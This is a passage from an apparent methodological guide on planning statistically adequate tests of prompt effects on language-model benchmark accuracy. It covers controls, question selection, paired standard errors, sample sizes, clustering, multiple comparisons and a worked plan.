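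Tone may not be the reason, because the prompts also gave different instructions. The neutral prompt asked for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option", the rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", and the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully. Kumar told *Fortune* that rude and threatening language produces shorter responses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest replies to the threatening prompt.

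## How to design a prompt check that can detect a real effect

A test with 50 questions cannot reliably detect a difference of two questions, however many times the evaluator repeats it. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by calculating in advance how many questions they need. The whole procedure has eight steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Fix the smallest difference in accuracy that would matter.
3. Choose the prompts to compare, including controls.
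4. Choose questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.
5. Fix the scoring rules, the token limit and the rules for retrying failed calls.
6. Calculate the number of questions and runs.
7. Write down the analysis before the main runs.
8. Report enough detail for someone else to redo the analysis.

### The claim and the smallest difference that matters

A prompt check needs a more specific claim than "personas help". For example, it could test whether an expert role matched to the subject changes a particular model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions, compared with no system prompt. An evaluator needs a test for a difference to show that a persona works, and an equivalence test to show that the choice of prompt can safely be ignored.

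The smallest difference that matters depends on the decision. If two models are 1 percentage point apart on a leaderboard, a prompt effect of 2 points could reverse their order. If a persona doubles the cost of each reply, a gain of half a point may not be worth paying for. The evaluator should fix this margin before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the results satisfy. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale on the grounds that it is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators.

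### Prompts and controls

An expert role adds several things to a prompt at once, including extra text, a role of some kind and the name of a field. Each control tests whether one of these could explain a change in score.

| Prompt | Example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expert role | "You are an expert physicist." | |
| No system prompt | | Whether the role has any effect |
| Paraphrased role | "Answer as a specialist in physics would." | Whether the effect depends on one wording |
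| Text of the same length | "The next question has several options." | Whether any extra text would do the same |
| Mismatched role | "You are an expert historian." | Whether the field has to be the right one |

The user message should be identical in every condition. Mehta controlled for length by padding prompts with spaces to the same number of characters, but the number of tokens still differed by more than 5% in 39% of the comparisons. Neutral sentences are a more natural control, though their content could affect the answers.

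Each comparison should change only one factor. An evaluator interested in both a role and JSON output can run all four combinations: neither, the role alone, JSON alone, and both. This measures each factor's effect twice on every question. Detecting whether the role's effect differs in JSON takes about four times as many questions as detecting an average effect of the same size.

The evaluator should also interleave runs of the different prompts instead of finishing one prompt before starting the next. Otherwise, a change in the provider's system halfway through could look like an effect of the prompt.

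### Choosing the questions

The best questions are ones the model gets right roughly 30% to 80% of the time. The table shows how many questions an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a prompt that raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.2 on every question. It assumes one run per prompt and equally hard questions.

| Chance of a correct answer before | Chance after | Questions needed |
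|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34.4% | 1,800 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 1,600 |
| 80% | 83.0% | 2,600 |
| 98% | 98.4% | 22,000 |

Answers to questions of medium difficulty vary more between runs, but the effect of the prompt grows faster than this noise does.

Selecting such questions mainly reduces the number of model calls needed. Suppose they make up a quarter of a benchmark and the prompt has no effect on the rest. A 2-point difference on the whole benchmark is then an 8-point difference on the selected quarter. The evaluator can detect the effect with about 550 selected questions instead of 2,200 drawn from the whole benchmark. The result applies directly only to the selected questions, so it is worth running a random sample of the others to check that their scores barely change.

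The evaluator must select the questions using separate runs from those used to compare the prompts. In an extreme case, a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly under any prompt, and the evaluator keeps only the questions it got wrong under the plain prompt. If the same run also serves as the baseline, the plain prompt scores 0% and any other prompt scores about 50%.

Fresh runs remove most, but not all, of this bias. If the questions are selected using only the plain prompt, some will be hard mainly because of that prompt's wording, and another prompt will tend to do better on them. The selection runs should therefore use all the prompts equally, or a prompt outside the comparison.

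### Scoring, token limits and retries

The evaluator can use a small pilot to fix the scoring program and set a token limit that almost no reply reaches. Parse failures can count as wrong in the main analysis, but if the smallest difference that matters is 2 points, a 1-point gap in failure rates between prompts could account for half of it.

The retry rule for failed calls should be the same for every prompt. An evaluator who later corrects the scoring program should report the result with and without the corrections, as Kassis did after fixing two errors in the scoring of the bioinformatics problems. The profile's loss was 10.0 points with the fixes and 9.4 without them.

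### The standard error of a paired difference

Suppose the model answers N questions once under each of two prompts, getting b questions right only under the first prompt and c right only under the second. If each question is scored +1 in the first case, −1 in the second, and 0 when the two results agree, the average score is (b − c)/N, which is the first prompt's accuracy minus the second's.

The square of every +1 and −1 is 1, so the average square is (b + c)/N. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

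variance = (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²

The standard error of an average is the square root of the variance divided by N, which simplifies to

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Ku's experiment with shuffled answer options, on 1,037 LSAT questions, provides two contrasting examples.

| | GPT-5 | R1-distilled Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right only in the original order | 3 | 150 |
| Right only in the shuffled order | 2 | 158 |
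| Shuffled minus original | −0.1 points | +0.8 points |
| Standard error | 0.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 90% interval | −0.5 to +0.3 | −2.0 to +3.6 |

The 90% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. It matches an equivalence test at the 5% level, so a model passes only if its whole interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 2 points, GPT-5 passes and the small Qwen model fails, because its interval includes a gain of 3.6 points.

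These intervals assume that the difference follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation with only five discordant pairs. An exact calculation supports the same conclusion for GPT-5. Three losses in 1,037 questions imply, with 95% confidence, a true loss rate below 0.75%, so a fall of 2 points would be very unlikely even with no gains to offset the losses.

The approximation is worst when there are no discordant pairs, because the standard error is then zero and the result looks certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, describe the same problem for a model that gets every question right. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained a model's true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired comparisons were also too narrow on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals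 for small paired comparisons.

Many studies do not report b and c, but the standard error can be approximated without them. Wang found that when two models have similar accuracy p, the standard error of their difference is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N). For the two examples above, this formula gives 0.3 points for GPT-5 and 1.5 for Qwen. The approximation is good enough for a rough reading of someone else's results, but not for an equivalence claim.

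### The number of questions

Let d be the share of questions that are discordant and δ the true difference in accuracy, both written as fractions. The number of questions needed to detect the difference is about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result when the difference is real. Kotawala (2026) checked this method in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* by drawing samples of the recommended size from real benchmark results for three pairs of models. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of these samples.

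To show equivalence within a margin m when the true difference is zero, the formula is

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / m²

The table applies both formulas to a difference of 2 points, and also shows the limits of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions.

| Discordant questions | Questions to detect 2 points | Questions to show equivalence within 2 points | Difference detectable on GPQA Diamond | Narrowest margin for equivalence on GPQA Diamond |
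|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,100 | 4.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2,100 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 4,300 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 5,900 | 6,400 | 10.7 | 11.4 |

Halving the difference between two prompts roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. One run of GPQA Diamond per prompt is therefore almost useless for detecting a 2-point effect. A 2-point difference would not be significant even if all the discordant pairs favoured the same prompt, because that would be only four pairs and the exact test needs at least six. When Fan compared free text with JSON on this benchmark, 13% of Claude Opus 4.7's paired results were discordant. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and the observed difference was 4.

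The discordant rate matters as much as the number of questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports that one change with a gain of 3.0 points gave stronger evidence than another with a gain of 3.5, because the first flipped fewer answers. An evaluator therefore needs a separate calculation for each pair of prompts.

These sample sizes are approximate because they assume one run per prompt, independent questions and a good estimate of the discordant rate from a pilot. The exact form of McNemar's test is also slightly conservative. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, its typical power was 76% when the formula predicted 80%. The sample sizes for equivalence also assume a true difference of exactly zero, which is optimistic. If the true difference is 0.5 points and 30% of questions are discordant, showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 8,200 questions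 instead of 6,400.

A test planned with a power calculator can also have too few questions. Kotawala considered two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results. The correct number of questions is 1,028. Three common tools and formulas lead to 515 if the user multiplies their figure for two independent groups by one minus the correlation.

When accuracy is near 100%, it is more useful to set the equivalence margin as a relative rise in errors than as a change in accuracy. GPT-5 made only 12 errors on Ku's 1,037 questions, so an evaluator might decide that a 25% rise in errors would matter, which is a margin of about 0.3 percentage points. If 0.5% of questions are discordant, as in the shuffling test, showing equivalence within that margin takes about 4,800 questions. Allowing a 50% rise in errors reduces the number to about 1,200.

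### Extra runs or new questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows how much extra runs can reduce the noise in a comparison. With K runs per prompt,

variance of the difference = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / N

Here σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the results under prompts A and B vary between runs of the same question, and ω² measures how much the true effect of the prompt varies from question to question. Running each question more times shrinks only the σ terms, while adding questions shrinks all three terms.

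Suppose ω² is 0.02, which means that the effect of the prompt on individual questions has a standard deviation of 14 points, and the two σ terms add up to 0.28. About 30% of questions are then discordant in a single run. To detect an average difference of 2 points, an evaluator needs:

| Runs per question | Questions | Calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 940 | 9,400 |
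| Unlimited | 390 | |

For a fixed number of calls, new questions are always at least as good as extra runs of the same questions. Extra runs are useful when questions are limited, but in this example, no number of runs would be enough with fewer than 390 questions.

Miller gives the example of a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Going from one run to ten reduces the detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example uses 1/9 for ω², but Miller's stated assumptions imply 1/12, which would give 12.9 and 6.8 points, a similar reduction.

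Repeated runs can help more when the two conditions are very similar. Wang compared two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. The noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the noise from the model's varying answers, so averaging 36 runs would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter. Comparing two prompts on the same model might give a similar result, but a pilot has to confirm this.

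The pilot should estimate the noise between runs from the results on each question, which is much more reliable than taking the standard deviation of a few overall scores. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions, the variance estimate based on overall scores was 500 times as variable as the one based on individual questions.

Setting the temperature to 0 is not a good substitute for repeats. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance of a single run stays the same, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it.

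### Questions that share a source

All the formulas above treat questions as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. For instance, some LSAT reading questions share a passage, and Ku's tests did not adjust for this.

Drawing many problems from a few templates can make a score much less precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each grade-school math problem. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The second figure is higher because variants of the same template add little new information.

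The usual correction multiplies the number of questions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. When the check compares two prompts, ρ should be the correlation of the differences between their scores, not of the scores themselves, because a hard template lowers the score under both prompts and much of its effect cancels. If each template has ten variants and the differences have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the check needs almost twice as many questions.

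Even a small correlation within groups of questions can greatly increase the number of questions needed if the groups are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro by its 14 subjects, with an average of 859 questions each. For one pair of models, a within-subject correlation of 0.036 raised the required number of questions from 432 to about 13,600. This correction is appropriate only if the evaluator wants to generalise to new subjects. An evaluator making a claim about just these 14 subjects can draw questions from each one, without treating the subjects as a random sample.

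Once the results are in, Miller's clustered standard error handles the groups:

standard error = √( Σ_groups (Σ_questions in group (D_i − D̄))² ) / N

D_i is +1, −1 or 0 for each question, as before, and D̄ is their average. If the questions in a group tend to change in the same direction, their deviations add up before they are squared, so the standard error grows.

Resampling whole groups is unreliable when there are only a few groups. When Qiu used this method to calculate 95% intervals, the intervals contained the correct score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with software tasks from two code repositories. Using a correlation estimated from other data raised these figures to between 93% and 98%, so a pilot with many sources is useful here too.

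### A random sample of wordings

Comparing one persona with one control supports a claim only about those two texts. Suppose the true accuracy of equivalent wordings varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, both for the persona and for the control. The difference between one wording of each then has a standard error of 1.4 points from the wording alone, however many questions the evaluator uses. The smallest detectable effect of personas in general is about 4 points. With ten random wordings of each, the smallest detectable effect is about 1.3 points.

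Using several wordings doesn't have to require more calls. The evaluator can divide the questions among the wordings at random, so that the model still answers each question once per condition. The questions that share a wording then form a cluster, and the clustered standard error includes the variation between wordings.

Comparing the best wording with the worst is a poor test, because the gap between them grows with the number of wordings tried. An evaluator who wants to find the best persona should choose it using one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

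Sometimes the aim is to describe the whole range of scores. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval, which estimates a model's scores under 100 prompts from about twice as many calls as a normal evaluation with one prompt. It samples combinations of prompts and questions so that each prompt and each question appears about equally often, then fills in the missing results with a statistical model. In the simplest version,

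probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

where θ_i is the quality of prompt i and β_j the difficulty of question j. Polo and colleagues suggest reporting the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get.

PromptEval's formula assumes that a better prompt is better on every question. This contradicts Sadrieh's finding that over half of the variability in individual results came from interactions between templates and questions. PromptEval may still estimate average scores well, since these interactions mostly cancel out in the average, but it should not be used to predict which answers a prompt will change.

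### Many comparisons and a written plan

Comparing every pair of five prompts takes ten tests. If none of the prompts has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 40%. The simplest solution is to name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as secondary.

If several comparisons are equally important, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Five comparisons then need about 1.5 times as many questions as one comparison for the same power, and the 40 in one of Kotawala's analyses need 2.1 times as many. Holm's method, which is slightly more powerful, compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

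An evaluator who wants to claim that all the prompts are equivalent doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because every pair has to pass its equivalence test. Requiring every pair to pass also makes the claim harder to establish. With three independent tests at 80% power, the chance that all three pass is 51%.

A written plan lets readers tell these planned tests from ones chosen after seeing the data. It should specify the questions, prompts, main comparison, margin, number of runs and how failures will be treated. Kassis fixed the samples, the comparisons and how profiles were matched to questions before the main runs, then listed every later change. For example, the provider rejected a planned high-reasoning setting, so Kassis tested a minimal one instead.

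The plan should also specify when to stop, because an evaluator who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one will get too many false positives. Special methods allow repeated checks, but Kotawala's version required about 2.15 times as many questions on MMLU-Pro.

### What to report

Readers need the following to check a comparison:

- the full text of every prompt, the exact model version, the dates and the settings, including the token limit
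- the number of questions, groups and runs, and how the evaluator chose the questions
- b and c for each pair of prompts, with the difference and its interval
- parse failures, cut-off replies and failed calls for each prompt
- the average number of input and output tokens
- the original plan and any changes to it.

You can report a result in one sentence, such as "The model scored 0.3 points higher with the expert role than with no system prompt (95% interval −1.0 to +1.6), and of 1,700 questions, it got 62 right only with the role and 57 right only without it." Publishing the result for every question is even better, because other people can then use a different margin or test.

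### A worked plan for a frontier model and a small model

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether giving a model an expert role that matches the subject changes its accuracy compared with no system prompt. The margin is 2 points for both models.

| | Frontier model | Small model (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Hard questions from SuperGPQA | MMLU-Pro |
| Pilot | 300 other questions, run twice per prompt | the same |
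| Expected discordant rate | 7% | 30% |
| Questions in the main test | 1,700 | 7,200 |
| Runs per prompt | 1 | 1 |

The 7% is based on Kassis's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored about 71% on SuperGPQA. The 30% is based on Ku's results for small models. If a pilot score falls outside 30% to 80%, the evaluator should choose another source of questions. If the discordant rate is higher than expected, the main test needs more questions.

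The role has 40 wordings, each used for an equal share of the questions. The two controls, a mismatched role and neutral text of the same length, also have 40 wordings each. The four conditions require 6,800 calls to the frontier model and 28,800 to the small one. These totals are slightly larger than the formulas give, to allow for a standard deviation of 1 point between wordings.

The main comparison should then have a standard error of about 0.66 points for either model. These are the possible kinds of result for each:

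| Role minus no prompt | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | −1.0 to +1.6 | −0.8 to +1.4 | Any average effect is smaller than 2 points. |
| +1.2 | −0.1 to +2.5 | +0.1 to +2.3 | Inconclusive. There may be no effect or one large enough to matter. |
| +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 | +1.4 to +3.6 | The role raises accuracy, but perhaps by less than 2 points. |
| +4.0 | +2.7 to +5.3 | +2.9 to +5.1 | The role raises accuracy by more than 2 points. |
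| −2.5 | −3.8 to −1.2 | −3.6 to −1.4 | The role lowers accuracy, but perhaps by less than 2 points. |

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares puzzles in English and Korean, found that four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by no more than 4.8 points, well within its margin of 10. The plan above can't produce that result because its intervals are too wide. It would need about 50% more questions.

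If the expert role raises accuracy, the controls help explain why. If neutral text produces the same gain, within the margin, the role is probably not the cause. If only roles help, but the mismatched role works as well as the expert one, the named field is probably irrelevant. The evaluator can credit the matching field only if the expert role also beats the mismatched role.

A significant result for one model and not for the other does not show that the role affects them differently. Suppose the small model gains a significant 1.5 points and the frontier model gains a nonsignificant 0.3. The gains differ by 1.2 points with a standard error of about 0.9, so the difference could easily be chance. Even a significant difference could come from the questions, since each model answers a different set. Ruling this out would require giving both models the same questions, and attributing the difference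 to model size would require testing several models of each size.
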